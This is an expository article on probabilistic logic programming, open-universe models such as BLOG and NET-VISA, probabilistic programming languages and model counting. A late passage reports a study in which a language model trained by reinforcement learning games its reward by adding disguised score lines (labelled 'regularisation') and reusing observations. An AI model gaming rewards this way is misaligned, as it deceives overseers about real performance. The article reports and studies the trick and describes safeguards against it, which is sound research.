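The number before the double colon is the probability of the fact, and ":-" means "if". The third line is the wiring rule, where X can be any pump.

### One world for each choice of facts

Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, define the meaning of such a program in two steps. First, each probabilistic fact is independently kept or deleted at random. Then the remaining facts and the rules form an ordinary logic program, whose consequences determine whether every other atom is true. Each combination of choices leads to exactly one possible world, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices.

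| Facts kept | Alarm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | silent | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| a leaks | sounds | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| b leaks | sounds | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| both leak | sounds | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |

The alarm is silent only in the first world, so it sounds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. (For larger programs, ProbLog avoids listing the worlds by converting the program into a weighted formula.)

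This definition goes back to the early 1990s. Poole, in *The Independent Choice Logic and Beyond*, describes his version as a set of independent choices and a logic program that gives their consequences. Taisuke Sato published the same idea in 1995 under the name "distribution semantics", which is still used. *The Magic of Logical Inference in Probabilistic Programming* (2011) explains that Sato's version also covers infinitely many facts. It is enough to define a distribution over the first n facts, for every n, as long as summing out the last fact always gives the distribution over the facts before it.

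### What the three lines assume

The engineers' two numbers and the wiring rule left the alarm's probability anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The program narrows this range to 0.44 by adding the assumptions that the leaks are independent and that nothing except a leak can set off the alarm. The second assumption follows from the way a logic program treats every atom that it can't derive as false. Fierens and colleagues show the effect with a single rule, "a if b". As a formula of first-order logic, the rule is true in three of the four possible worlds, but as a logic program it has only one model, in which a and b are both false. The rules for an atom act as its definition, so in ProbLog the wiring rule means "the alarm sounds if *and only if* some pump leaks".

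A modeller who rejects either assumption can add facts. Adding "1/56::fault" and "alarm :- fault" allows false alarms again and reproduces the example model from the first section exactly, with the alarm at 0.45. To make b leak only when a does, the modeller can replace the fact for leaks(b) in the original program with "2/3::spreads" and "leaks(b) :- leaks(a), spreads". Pump b still leaks with probability 0.2, but the alarm now has probability 0.3, the lowest value in the range. So only the random facts have to be independent, and rules can create dependence between the atoms derived from them.

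The probabilities are also easier to learn than the weights of Markov logic. If pump a leaked on 30 of 100 logged days, the estimate is 0.3, whatever else the program contains. Incomplete logs take more work. In an example from *SMProbLog* (Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig, 2023), a neighbour phones if the alarm sounds and she is at home. Over 100 days she is out on 50, phones on 14, and stays at home without phoning on 36. Nobody recorded the alarm. Starting from a guess of 0.4 for the probability of an alarm, the learning algorithm counts 0.4 of an alarm for each day she is out, so the new estimate is (50 × 0.4 + 14) / 100 = 0.34. The next round gives 0.31, and the estimates converge to 0.28, the fraction of her days at home on which she phoned.

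### More pumps

The line "0.2::leaks(X) :- pump(X)" gives every listed pump its own independent fact. Each pump leaks with probability 0.2 however many pumps the room has, whereas in Markov logic the leak probability changed with the number of pumps. With n pumps, the alarm sounds with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.36 for two pumps and 0.893 for ten. Adding unread sensors doesn't change the probability of any combination of leaks either, because a rule such as "the sensor flags the pump if the pump leaks" only adds a consequence to each world.

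### A hard constraint as evidence

Suppose the two pumps share a motor, so at most one of them can leak on any day. A ProbLog rule can only derive things, not forbid them, so this constraint has to enter as evidence:

```
both :- leaks(a), leaks(b).
evidence(both, false).
```

Conditioning on the evidence removes the last world in the table and multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1/0.94. The probability that a leaks falls from 0.3 to 0.24 / 0.94 = 0.255, the probability that b leaks from 0.2 to 0.149, and the probability that the alarm sounds from 0.44 to 0.404. When the wiring rule is part of the program, it never causes this rescaling, because it is then a definition and rules out no combination of leaks.

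The figure of 0.255 is correct if 0.3 describes pumps that run independently and an inspector then reports that they aren't both leaking today. But if the engineers took 0.3 and 0.2 from days when the pumps already shared the motor, those numbers already reflect the constraint, and conditioning applies it a second time. The modeller should then use one choice with three outcomes, which Poole's logic allows: a leaks (0.3), b leaks (0.2) or neither does (0.5). This raises the alarm's probability from 0.44 to 0.5, whereas conditioning with the original labels lowers it. Conditioning gives the same answer only if the modeller labels the two facts 0.375 and 0.286.

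Constraints also make the probability that a pump leaks depend again on the number of pumps in the room. If n pumps each leak with probability 0.2 and at most one may leak, conditioning on this constraint gives each pump a probability of 1/(n + 4) of leaking, which is 0.167 for two pumps and 0.071 for ten.

### Rules with probabilities, and rules that loop

ProbLog also accepts a probability on a rule. Totis and colleagues explain that "0.9::alarm :- leaks(a)" is shorthand for a new random fact with probability 0.9 and a certain rule that requires both the leak and the new fact. With one such rule per pump, the alarm sounds with probability 1 − 0.73 × 0.82 = 0.401. If both pumps leak, it sounds with probability 0.99, since each leak has its own chance of triggering it. If both pumps instead depend on a single unreliable wire, the model needs one shared fact. The alarm then sounds with probability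 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.396, or 0.9 if both pumps leak.

The 0.9 on a rule is the probability that a pump's leak is enough by itself to trigger the alarm. This isn't quite the conditional probability in the engineers' third note, "if pump a leaks, the alarm sounds nine times out of ten", because b may be leaking too and may trigger the alarm when a fails to. The probability of the alarm given a leak in a is therefore 1 − 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.918.

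Rules may also refer back to themselves. Say that each pump develops a fault of its own with probability 0.3 or 0.2, and that a leak in either pump can spread to the other, with probability 0.5 in each direction:

```
leaks(X) :- fault(X).
leaks(X) :- leaks(Y), spreads(Y,X).
```

Pump a leaks if it has a fault, or if pump b has one and the leak spreads, so it leaks with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.37. The probability of the alarm stays at 0.44, because a leak can spread only if a pump is already leaking. With probability 0.14, neither pump has a fault but both spreading facts hold. The "if and only if" formula would then allow a world in which both pumps leak, each because of the other. A logic program excludes this world, because an atom is true only if the rules can derive it from the facts.

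Fierens and colleagues use the same reasoning for people who start smoking because their friends smoke, and for paths through a network. They point out that Markov logic can't define "there is a path from x to y" in general, because first-order logic can require a relation to be transitive but can't pick out the smallest such relation. Two other languages in the family, Poole's logic and Sato's PRISM, are stricter than ProbLog. Neither allows loops like this one, and PRISM also allows at most one rule for an atom to apply at a time. The wiring rule breaks this restriction when both pumps leak, so in PRISM the second case would have to read "b leaks and a doesn't".

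### Negation with no answer, or several

In a logic program, "not p" means that the rules fail to derive p. This causes no difficulty in a rule such as "quiet if not alarm". Cozman and Mauá (2017), in *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs*, explain that every choice of facts still leads to exactly one world as long as no loop passes through a "not". The following rules do contain such a loop. The room has two standby pumps, c and d, and each starts if the alarm sounds and the other hasn't started:

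```
starts(c) :- alarm, not starts(d).
starts(d) :- alarm, not starts(c).
```

When the alarm sounds, the rules are satisfied if exactly one of c and d starts, and they don't determine which. ProbLog treats such a program as invalid, but researchers have proposed several ways to give it a meaning.

The first approach uses the *well-founded model*, which marks atoms true or false where the rules force a value and leaves the rest undefined. "c starts" is undefined with probability 0.44. The second uses *stable models*. A set of atoms is a stable model if the rules derive exactly that set when it is used to evaluate every "not". The standby program has two stable models when the alarm sounds. The "credal" semantics, which Cozman and Mauá take from earlier work by Thomas Lukasiewicz, allows every way of dividing a choice's probability among its stable models, so a query gets a range of probabilities.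 The lower bound is the total probability of the choices for which the query is true in every stable model, and the upper bound is the total for those for which it is true in at least one.

LP-MLN, which Lee and Wang (2016), in *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics*, introduced, combines stable models with the weights of Markov logic. A world counts if it is a stable model of the rules it satisfies, and the weights of those rules set its score as in Markov logic. Every valid ProbLog program has an LP-MLN version with the same probabilities, in which a fact's weight is ln p if it is true and ln(1 − p) if it is false. For the standby pumps, however, LP-MLN gives an answer that nobody would guess from the leak probabilities:

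| Approach | c starts | c or d starts | Pump a leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-founded model | undefined with probability 0.44 | undefined with probability 0.44 | 0.3 |
| Credal bounds | 0 to 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| Equal shares for each choice's models | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| LP-MLN | 0.306 | 0.611 | 0.417 |

In LP-MLN, each choice with a leak counts twice because it has two stable models. The scores sum to 0.56 + 2 × 0.44 = 1.44, so the probability that pump a leaks rises from 0.3 to 0.6 / 1.44 = 0.417, although the new rules only describe what happens after the alarm.

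Cozman and Mauá prefer the credal bounds. They object that the well-founded model can't reason by cases, as the third column of the table shows. In each stable model, one of the standby pumps starts, yet the well-founded model leaves it undefined whether either does. They also ask what a probability of "undefined" could mean, since probability is supposed to measure uncertainty about whether something is true or false. In favour of the bounds, they argue that if a program doesn't specify a preference between two outcomes, the results shouldn't show one. If the modeller believes that c and d are equally likely to win the race, equal shares do give the right answer, but it is safer to write that belief into the program. Adding the fact "0.5::c_first", with rules that start c if it holds and d if it doesn't, removes the loop, and every approach in the table then gives 0.22.

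Some loops leave no stable model at all. Consider adding this rule to the original three lines:

```
bad :- leaks(a), leaks(b), not bad.
```

If both pumps leak, "bad" is derivable exactly when it is false, so this choice has no stable model. The credal semantics then gives the whole program no meaning, even though this choice has a probability of only 0.06. The well-founded model leaves "bad" undefined with probability 0.06 and keeps the probability that a leaks at 0.3. LP-MLN discards the choice and rescales the others, so a leaks with probability 0.255, as if the modeller had entered "at most one pump leaks" as evidence. Programmers who use stable models write rules like this on purpose to rule out unwanted combinations. Cozman and Mauá's own graph-colouring program uses one to stop neighbouring points from having the same colour.

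Weights are most useful when the information conflicts. In Lee and Wang's example, one database lists a bird, Jo, as resident and another lists it as migratory, while a rule says that no bird is both. Without weights, the combined program has no stable model. If the resident entry has weight 2 and the migratory entry has weight 1, Jo is a resident bird with probability 0.67, a migratory bird with probability 0.24, and not known to be a bird with probability 0.09.

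Bounds can also come from the data rather than from loops. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* describes an urn in which 30 per cent of the balls are red, 10 per cent are blue, and 60 per cent are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. A belief function assigns the 0.6 to the pair "blue or yellow" without dividing it, so the probability of blue lies between 0.1 (the belief) and 0.7 (the plausibility). The paper allows rules to use such facts alongside ordinary probabilistic ones. Cozman and Mauá prove that the lower bounds of the credal semantics are always a belief function, so the two approaches have the same mathematical structure.

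### Setting a fact by hand

A rule in a logic program runs in one direction, here from the leak to the alarm, so it is natural to read the leak as the cause of the alarm. This reading lets us ask what would happen if someone intervened. In the three-line program, a silent alarm proves that neither pump is leaking. But if the alarm is silent because a technician has disconnected the siren, pump a still leaks with probability 0.3. Likewise, hearing the alarm raises the probability of a leak in pump a to 0.3 / 0.44 = 0.68, but setting it off with the test button leaves that probability at 0.3.

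To model an intervention like this, one deletes every rule that concludes the changed atom, then adds the atom as a fact if someone has made it true. Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, stress the difference between this and conditioning. However, in their smoking and cancer example, smoking is an independent random fact, so observing it and setting it give the same answer. The answers differ only for atoms that have causes in the program, like the alarm.

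A harder kind of question combines the two, such as whether the alarm that sounded today would have sounded if pump a had been dry. The usual method, the twin network, makes two copies of the rules, one for what happened and one for what would have happened, with the same random facts in both. In the second copy, only b can trigger the alarm, so the answer is the probability that b leaks given that the alarm sounded, 0.2 / 0.44 = 0.455. Without that evidence, it would be 0.2.

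Copying the whole program takes a lot of computation. Habib and colleagues instead rewrite a single copy, replacing the changed atom with a fixed value in the rules that use it, and they report that this cuts inference time by about 35 per cent. The rewritten program contains only the hypothetical alarm, so questions that also involve the alarm that actually sounded, like the one above, still need a program that contains both.

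Loops through negation make the causal reading harder to keep. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, argue that adding an unobserved effect should never change the probability of its causes. LP-MLN violates this principle even without a loop. In one example, an atom p with weight ln 2 has probability 2/3. Adding a rule "q if not p" with the same weight lowers that probability to 4/7, although q is only an effect.

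Dividing each choice's probability equally among its stable models also violates the principle, as they show with a story about two people who might answer a doorbell. The same problem arises with the standby pumps if c delivers its water through one of two valves, where each valve opens if c starts and the other valve stays shut. When the alarm sounds, c starts in two of the three stable models, so its probability of starting rises from 0.22 to 0.293. If a technician locks one valve shut, the probability falls back to 0.22, even though the valve doesn't influence which pump starts first.

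They fix this by working through the program in causal order, one loop at a time. Their method first divides the probability between the pumps, then divides c's share between the valves, so c starts with probability 0.22 with or without the valves. They also require every choice of facts to have at least one stable model. Discarding a choice because its consequences are contradictory, as LP-MLN does with "bad", would mean drawing conclusions about causes from their effects. When no loop passes through a "not", their method gives the same probabilities as ProbLog.

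## Unknown objects and probabilistic programming

The ProbLog line that gives every pump its own chance of leaking works for any number of pumps, but only if someone has listed them, and often nobody has. An engineer who has just taken over the machine room may know only that there are "about two" pumps behind the panels. An open-universe probability model handles this by assigning probabilities to worlds that can differ in which objects they contain.

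### Drawing the number of objects at random

BLOG, short for Bayesian logic, is a language that Brian Milch and Russell designed for such models. In BLOG the machine room takes three lines:

```
#Pump ~ Poisson(2);
Leaks(p) ~ Boolean(0.2);
Alarm = exists Pump p Leaks(p);
```

The first line is a number statement, which adds objects to the world. A Poisson distribution with mean 2 gives n pumps the probability e^(−2) × 2ⁿ / n!. The probability is 0.135 for no pumps, 0.271 for one and 0.271 for two, and the number of pumps has no upper limit. The second line is a dependency statement, which sets a property of each pump. The third defines the alarm as sounding exactly when at least one pump leaks.

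The alarm is silent if every pump is dry, which has probability 0.8ⁿ in a room with n pumps. Averaging over n gives

P(silent) = Σ e^(−2) × 2ⁿ / n! × 0.8ⁿ = e^(−2) × e^(1.6) = e^(−0.4) = 0.670,

so the alarm sounds with probability 0.330. With exactly two such pumps it would be 0.36. The average number of pumps is the same, but taking one pump out of a two-pump room lowers the alarm's probability to 0.2, while adding one raises it only to 0.488.

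Evidence can also change beliefs about what exists. Hearing the alarm raises the expected number of pumps from 2 to about 2.8, and silence lowers it to 1.6.

### One history for each world

Objects can also generate other objects. *Unifying Logic and Probability* extends the burglary and earthquake example, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised, to an unknown number of geological fault regions, one to three with equal probability, each containing between zero and four houses, again with equal probability:

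```
#Region ~ UniformInt(1, 3);
#House(FaultRegion = r) ~ UniformInt(0, 4);
```

FaultRegion is an origin function, which links each house to the region that generated it. Each region has an earthquake with probability 0.002, each house has a burglary with probability 0.003, and each house has an alarm that responds to both.

A region's earthquake is either true or false, and each of its houses has four combinations of burglary and alarm. One region can therefore turn out in 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 ways. With one, two or three regions, that makes 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 worlds of non-zero probability. Here is how the model generates one of them:

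| Step | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Number of regions | 2 | 1/3 |
| Earthquake in region 1 | no | 0.998 |
| Earthquake in region 2 | no | 0.998 |
| Houses in region 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Houses in region 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Burglary in region 1's house | no | 0.997 |
| Burglary in region 2's house | yes | 0.003 |
| Alarm in region 1's house | silent | 0.99 |
| Alarm in region 2's house | sounds | 0.8 |

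The first seven numbers multiply to 0.0000397, which is the figure Russell gives. Including the two alarms brings the world's probability to 0.0000315.

This multiplication is correct only if no other sequence of steps leads to the same world. Suppose a world recorded only that there are two regions and one house. Either region could have generated the house, so the world's probability would be the sum of the probabilities of the two histories. In larger worlds, the number of possible histories would grow quickly. BLOG avoids the sum by making each object's origin part of its identity, as in "the first house in region 2". Each world can then be produced by only one sequence of steps.

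Every well-formed BLOG model defines exactly one probability distribution, even when there are infinitely many possible worlds. In a well-formed model, no variable depends on itself and no chain of causes goes back forever. No algorithm can check these conditions for every model, though simple syntactic rules guarantee them in many cases.

### Two reports, one pump

When the objects are unknown, two observations may also be of the same object. Suppose two inspectors each independently examine one pump picked at random in the machine room, where the number of pumps is unknown. Given that the room has at least one pump, they examined the same one with probability 0.58. Both then report a leak. The probability of this is 0.2 if they saw the same pump, since a single leak accounts for both reports, and 0.04 if they saw different pumps, since both pumps must leak. The reports therefore raise the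 probability that they saw the same pump to 0.87.

Programs that build databases of academic papers have the same problem, because citations are strings of text that have no identifiers and often contain mistakes. In 2002 the search engine CiteSeer listed over 120 distinct books by Russell and Peter Norvig, who are known for a single textbook. The BLOG model generates researchers with names, then their papers with titles, and then citations. For each citation, it picks a paper and garbles its details according to a grammar. Conditioning on the actual strings gives probabilities for which papers exist and which citations refer to them. The more citations a paper has, the more accurately the model interprets each one, since all of them must agree on the title and author.

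A version of this model, trained without labelled examples, made a third to a half as many errors as CiteSeer on four standard test sets. Each set was small, with roughly 300 to 500 citations to between 150 and 300 papers, according to Russell's slides for a talk also entitled *Unifying Logic and Probability*.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The best-known application is NET-VISA, which looks for underground explosions for the organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Stations around the world record seismic waves, and software must infer which events produced them. About 90 per cent of the detections are false. NET-VISA's model generates events with a time, place, depth and magnitude. It gives each station its own rate of false detections and a probability of detecting each type of wave, which depends on the event's size and distance. Given the detections, the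 program searches for the most probable history of events.

For 2009, the organisation's automated bulletin missed 27.4 per cent of 27,294 events with magnitudes between 3 and 4, while NET-VISA missed 11.1 per cent, so it found about 4,400 more. Comparisons with dense regional sensor networks suggested that NET-VISA also found up to 50 per cent more real events than the final bulletin, which human analysts produce. It located North Korea's February 2013 test 0.75 km from the tunnel entrance. These figures come from Russell, whose group built the system. The monitoring organisation's own early tests, published in 2017, showed a smaller benefit, with about 40 per cent fewer missed events.

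Adoption has been slow. *Unifying Logic and Probability* reported that the organisation had recommended NET-VISA to its member states. By June 2023, according to *The Effects of Uniform Prior and Event Definition Criteria on the NET-VISA* (2023), the International Data Centre in Vienna had deployed it to produce a bulletin called VSEL3. Analysts use its results to find events the standard list missed. But a talk at the same conference, *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023), described the software as still under development. In 2024 the centre's standard automatic processing still relied on an older method, global association.

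### Programs as probability models

A BLOG model specifies what can exist and what depends on what. A probabilistic program instead defines a distribution with ordinary code that makes random choices. Each run produces a trace, which is a record of everything that happened in it. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its random choices. Evidence is a condition that the trace must satisfy, and a query is any yes-or-no question about the trace.

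Russell's example is a program that rolls three dice. The evidence is that they sum to 13, and the query is whether the second die is even. There are 216 equally likely traces, and 21 of them sum to 13. If the second die shows 2, the other two must make 11, which they can do in two ways. If it shows 4, they must make 9, in four ways, and if it shows 6, they must make 7, in six ways. The probability that the second die is even is therefore 12/21, or 4/7.

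Since a program can create objects in a loop whose length is random, it can also describe an open universe. The machine room can be written as a program that draws a number from the Poisson distribution, creates that many pumps, decides whether each one leaks, and sounds the alarm if any does.

Most of these languages offer three basic operations, as Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*. Sampling makes a random choice. Observing multiplies the run's weight by the probability of the data given the choices made so far. Scoring multiplies the weight by any number the programmer chooses, so it can express a soft constraint, much as a weighted formula does in Markov logic.

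Several probabilistic programming languages are in wide use. Church, an extension of the programming language Scheme, attracted cognitive scientists who wanted to model complex forms of learning. Stan, popular with applied statisticians, has a restricted syntax and a fixed set of unknown quantities, so the number of objects can't vary between runs. Pyro embeds probabilistic programs in Python and its machine-learning libraries. Gen lets the programmer customise the inference algorithm as well as the model.

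People disagree about which systems belong on this list. Russell had named IBAL as the first significant probabilistic programming language. In a letter to Communications of the ACM, Domingos and colleagues objected that Sato's PRISM and Poole's logic came long before IBAL and can also handle an unknown number of objects. Russell replied that he classed both with BLOG, as languages that define distributions over logical worlds. By contrast, the trace of an arbitrary program need not contain any objects or relations.

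### Calling the same function twice

In logic, Leaks(a) has one truth value in each world, whereas in a probabilistic program, leaks(a) is an instruction to make a random choice, and running it twice makes two independent choices. For a pump that leaks with probability 0.3, the two results agree with probability 0.58.

This can break a hard constraint without any error message. Suppose a program sets the alarm by calling leaks(a) and leaks(b), and a later line calls leaks(a) again to report the state of pump a. The alarm is silent with probability 0.56, and the new call then returns "leaks" with probability 0.3. The program therefore reports a leaking pump and a silent alarm in 16.8 per cent of runs, although its code appears to contain the wiring rule.

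The remedy is to memoise the function, so that it stores its result the first time it runs with a given argument and returns that result afterwards. It then behaves like a fixed function whose values are unknown, and pump a has the same leak state everywhere in the program. Church provides the keyword mem for this. Memoisation is wrong for a die, which should be sampled afresh on each roll, and for an instrument whose error varies between readings. If leaks vary by day, the program should memoise on both the pump and the day, so that the state of a can differ between Monday and Tuesday.

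### Conditions that programs handle badly

A hard constraint is easy to include if the program can compute it forwards, as it computes the alarm from the leaks. Constraints on the outcome of random choices are harder to include. The simplest method is to run the program many times and keep only the runs that satisfy the condition. For the dice, this keeps about one run in ten. But if fifty pumps each leak with probability 0.2 and the engineer knows that at most one is leaking, only about one run in 5,200 satisfies the condition.

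Other methods avoid starting afresh by walking from one acceptable run to another, changing a single random choice at a time. *Unifying Logic and Probability* warns that hard constraints may prevent such a walk from converging. If exactly one of pumps a and b leaks, the two acceptable cases differ in two choices, and changing either one alone breaks the rule. A walk that starts with pump a leaking therefore stays there forever, giving a probability of 1 that a leaks, when the correct probability is 0.24/0.38, or 0.63.

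Conditions with probability zero pose a different difficulty. If a leak's rate is a real number, no run will reproduce a gauge reading of exactly 2.31 litres an hour. The usual solution is to model the gauge's error and weight each run by how well it predicts the reading, which turns the hard constraint into a soft one. Without a model of the error, the question may not have a single answer. Suppose pumps a and b leak at rates that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we learn that the rates are equal. The average rate is 1/2 if this means their difference is extremely close to 0, but 2/3 if it means their ratio is extremely close to 1, because the same ratio allows a larger difference between large rates and so gives them more weight.

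Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved that no algorithm can compute conditional distributions in general. They constructed two random quantities that a program can generate to any desired accuracy, but no algorithm can compute the distribution of one given the exact value of the other, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. The result does not apply to most practical cases. Conditioning is computable if the program always halts and the evidence has positive probability, or if the measurements include noise of a known and well-behaved form.

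### Programs written by language models

To write a probabilistic program, a modeller has to know both the subject and the programming language, and decide in advance which variables matter. Researchers have started using language models to turn English descriptions into programs, which an inference engine then runs.

A test in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons as the descriptions. Each story gives some match results, followed by questions about how strong an athlete is, how hard she tried in a particular match, or who will win the next one. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, first translates the results and questions into code. It then writes out relevant background knowledge, such as that stronger athletes row faster, lists which variables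 depend on which, and writes a program in WebPPL, a relative of Church. The program memoises strength for each athlete, and effort for each athlete and match.

People answered the same questions, giving five guesses for each to express their uncertainty. In the first experiment, 78 people read stories that spelled out how strength and effort combine. In the second, 80 people read vaguer versions, and in the third, 20 people read stories with added remarks by other participants, such as that a player had pulled a muscle. The programs' answers generally agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. The same language model's direct answers, with or without written reasoning, matched people's less well, especially in the third experiment, although on the biathlon they matched about as well as the programs' answers did. When answering directly,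 the model tended to give surprising results too much weight, so a single loss by a fast runner could outweigh all the other evidence. The comparison doesn't cover stronger reasoning models, which Wong and colleagues expect to do better both at answering directly and at writing programs.

The programs had errors like those described in the earlier sections. Sometimes the code didn't average the rowers' speeds to get a canoe's speed, even though the background text defined it that way. More seriously, the model often mishandled time. A pulled muscle should weaken an athlete in every later match, so the program needs a rule that checks whether "there exists an earlier match in which she pulled a muscle". The model often got this wrong until the researchers gave it a library of functions for "before" and "after". It could rearrange the ideas in its example programs but struggled to produce new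 ones.

Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, scaled this up to 14,912 stories about sport, healthcare and other topics, with Pyro programs. On stories that both projects covered, their programs gave answers close to those from Wong's programs. They then trained small language models to reproduce the programs' probabilities without running any code, which also brought the models closer to human judgments. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answering directly, was further from the programs' answers than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without this training. That is surprising, but a model also wrote the programs used as the benchmark, so a better answer would count as an error wherever a program made a bad assumption.

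### Programs that run but are wrong

Measuring how often such assumptions are bad requires knowing the right answer, so in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) generated data from known processes. They asked nine language models to write programs from descriptions that gave no hint of the right distribution. Depending on the model, 74 to 100 per cent of the programs ran. Of those that ran, between 15 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) were statistically wrong, meaning they predicted new data clearly worse than a correct program did. Ordinary software tests, which check that a program runs and returns numbers of the right shape, caught none of the wrong programs.

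A common error is to use a Poisson distribution for counts that vary more than it allows. In the machine room with its unknown number of pumps, the number of leaks per day is Poisson with mean 0.4, so the alarm sounds on 33 days in 100. If leaks instead happen only during pressure surges, which come on one day in ten and cause four leaks on average, the mean is still 0.4, but the alarm sounds on only about 10 days in 100. A program that uses the Poisson distribution still runs without errors and gets the average right. Simulating data from the fitted program and comparing it with the log would reveal the mistake, because the log has many more days without an alarm.

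Xu and colleagues used checks like this as feedback on 98 faulty programs written by the seven more capable language models. The feedback led to successful repairs in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for a review by another language model and 46 per cent for a bare request to fix the program. Telling the models that all software tests had passed lowered the rate to 36 per cent, apparently because it persuaded them that nothing was wrong. However, the checks cannot distinguish between two programs that predict the same data, even if one has the causes backwards, so a program that fits the log may still give the wrong answer about what happens when a technician disconnects the siren.

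A language model trained to write programs that score well can also raise its score without explaining the data any better. Karwowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write programs in PyMC, another Python-based language, that explain three yes-or-no observations. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that each program assigned to the data, as computed by the program itself. A program that treats the observations as fair coin flips gives each of the eight possible outcomes probability 1/8. Adding a line that multiplies the score of every run by 16 raises the reward, but it gives each outcome a "probability" of 2, so the probabilities sum to 16 instead of 1.

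The model began using such tricks within the first five training steps of both runs. Some programs used an observation twice, and some added scores under names like "regularisation", as if they were standard statistical practice. Across both runs, about 4 per cent of working programs contained an added score, while fewer than 1 per cent of programs from untrained models contained any such trick.

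Karwowski and colleagues prove that the tricks are impossible if the language requires a program to observe each data point exactly once and forbids it from adding arbitrary scores or adding distributions together without rescaling. The probabilities of all possible data sets then always sum to 1. These restrictions also exclude some legitimate models. Of 1,163 Stan models collected from the web, 62 per cent passed a checker based on these rules, unchanged or after mechanical edits. Many of the others used "improper" priors, which spread an infinite total weight over the unknown quantities. A very wide ordinary distribution could usually replace such a prior.

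## Computing the answer: counting, symmetry and sampling

Once a modeller has settled on a single probability model, every question about it comes down to dividing one sum over worlds by another. Each world gets a weight, which can be its probability or anything proportional to it, such as a Markov logic score. For a query Q and evidence E,

P(Q | E) = (total weight of the allowed worlds where Q and E are true) / (total weight of the allowed worlds where E is true).

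The allowed worlds are those that satisfy the hard constraints. Computer scientists call the total weight of these worlds a weighted model count, because in logic a "model" of a formula is a world in which the formula is true.

In the machine-room example, the five worlds can have weights 55, 1, 24, 14 and 6, which are the numbers of days out of 100 on which each occurs. The alarm sounds in worlds 2 to 5, with a total weight of 45. Exactly one pump leaks in worlds 3 and 4, with a total weight of 38. So if the alarm sounds, the probability that exactly one pump is leaking is 38/45, or about 0.84. The weights don't have to sum to 1, because any common factor cancels. If they are all equal, the ratio is Van Horn's formula, which divides one number of worlds by another.

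With fifty pumps, 2⁵⁰ + 1 worlds obey the wiring rule, which is more than a quadrillion.

### Why counting is harder than searching

Finding one world that obeys the wiring rule is easy, since every pump can be dry and the alarm silent. The same is true if pipes connect some of the pumps and a hard constraint forbids connected pumps from leaking on the same day, because "all dry" is still a solution. Four pumps in a ring have seven allowed patterns of leaks: none, any one pump, or either pair of opposite pumps. For large, irregular networks, nobody knows how to count the patterns in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the number of pumps. Each clause of this constraint mentions just two atoms, and Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte (2026) note in *Model Counting*, a report on a research meeting, that counting stays very hard for such formulas although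 finding one solution is easy.

Leslie Valiant introduced the class #P ("sharp P") in 1979 for problems that ask how many solutions a search problem has. Valiant's best-known example is the permanent of a matrix. Suppose n technicians must each take a different one of n pumps, and each technician is qualified for only some of them. Fast algorithms can find one complete assignment, but counting all of them means computing the permanent of the table of qualifications. Valiant showed that this is #P-complete, so a fast method for computing the permanent would give a fast method for counting the solutions of every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

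Seinosuke Toda later proved that a fast way to count would also give a fast way to solve problems with several alternating layers of "there exists" and "for all". One such problem is deciding whether there is a maintenance plan such that, whichever pumps fail, the technicians can be reassigned to keep the plant running.

### Compiling the rules into a circuit

Knowledge compilation does the difficult computation once, by rewriting the constraints in a form that makes the sums easy. One example is the ProbLog version of the machine room with false alarms, in which the alarm sounds exactly when a leaks, b leaks or there is a fault. The weights are 0.3 for a leaking and 0.7 for a dry, 0.2 for b leaking and 0.8 for b dry, and 1/56 for a fault and 55/56 for no fault. Both states of the alarm have weight 1, because the other atoms determine it.

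If every "or" joins alternatives that exclude each other, their weights can be added. If every "and" joins parts that share no atoms, their weights can be multiplied. The phrase "a leaks or b leaks" breaks the first condition, and adding 0.3 and 0.2 would count the days when both leak twice. The equivalent phrase "a leaks, or a is dry and b leaks" satisfies both conditions, and gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The whole model then takes four steps:

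| Step | Part of the circuit | Arithmetic | Result | Result if "b is dry" has weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b leaks, or b is dry and there is a fault | 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/56 | 0.214 | 0.2 |
| 2 | a leaks and b is in either state, or a is dry and step 1 holds | 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.8) + 0.7 × step 1 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| 3 | a and b are dry and there is no fault | 0.7 × 0.8 × 55/56 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 4 | the alarm sounds and step 2 holds, or it is silent and step 3 holds | step 2 + step 3 | 1 | 0.2 |

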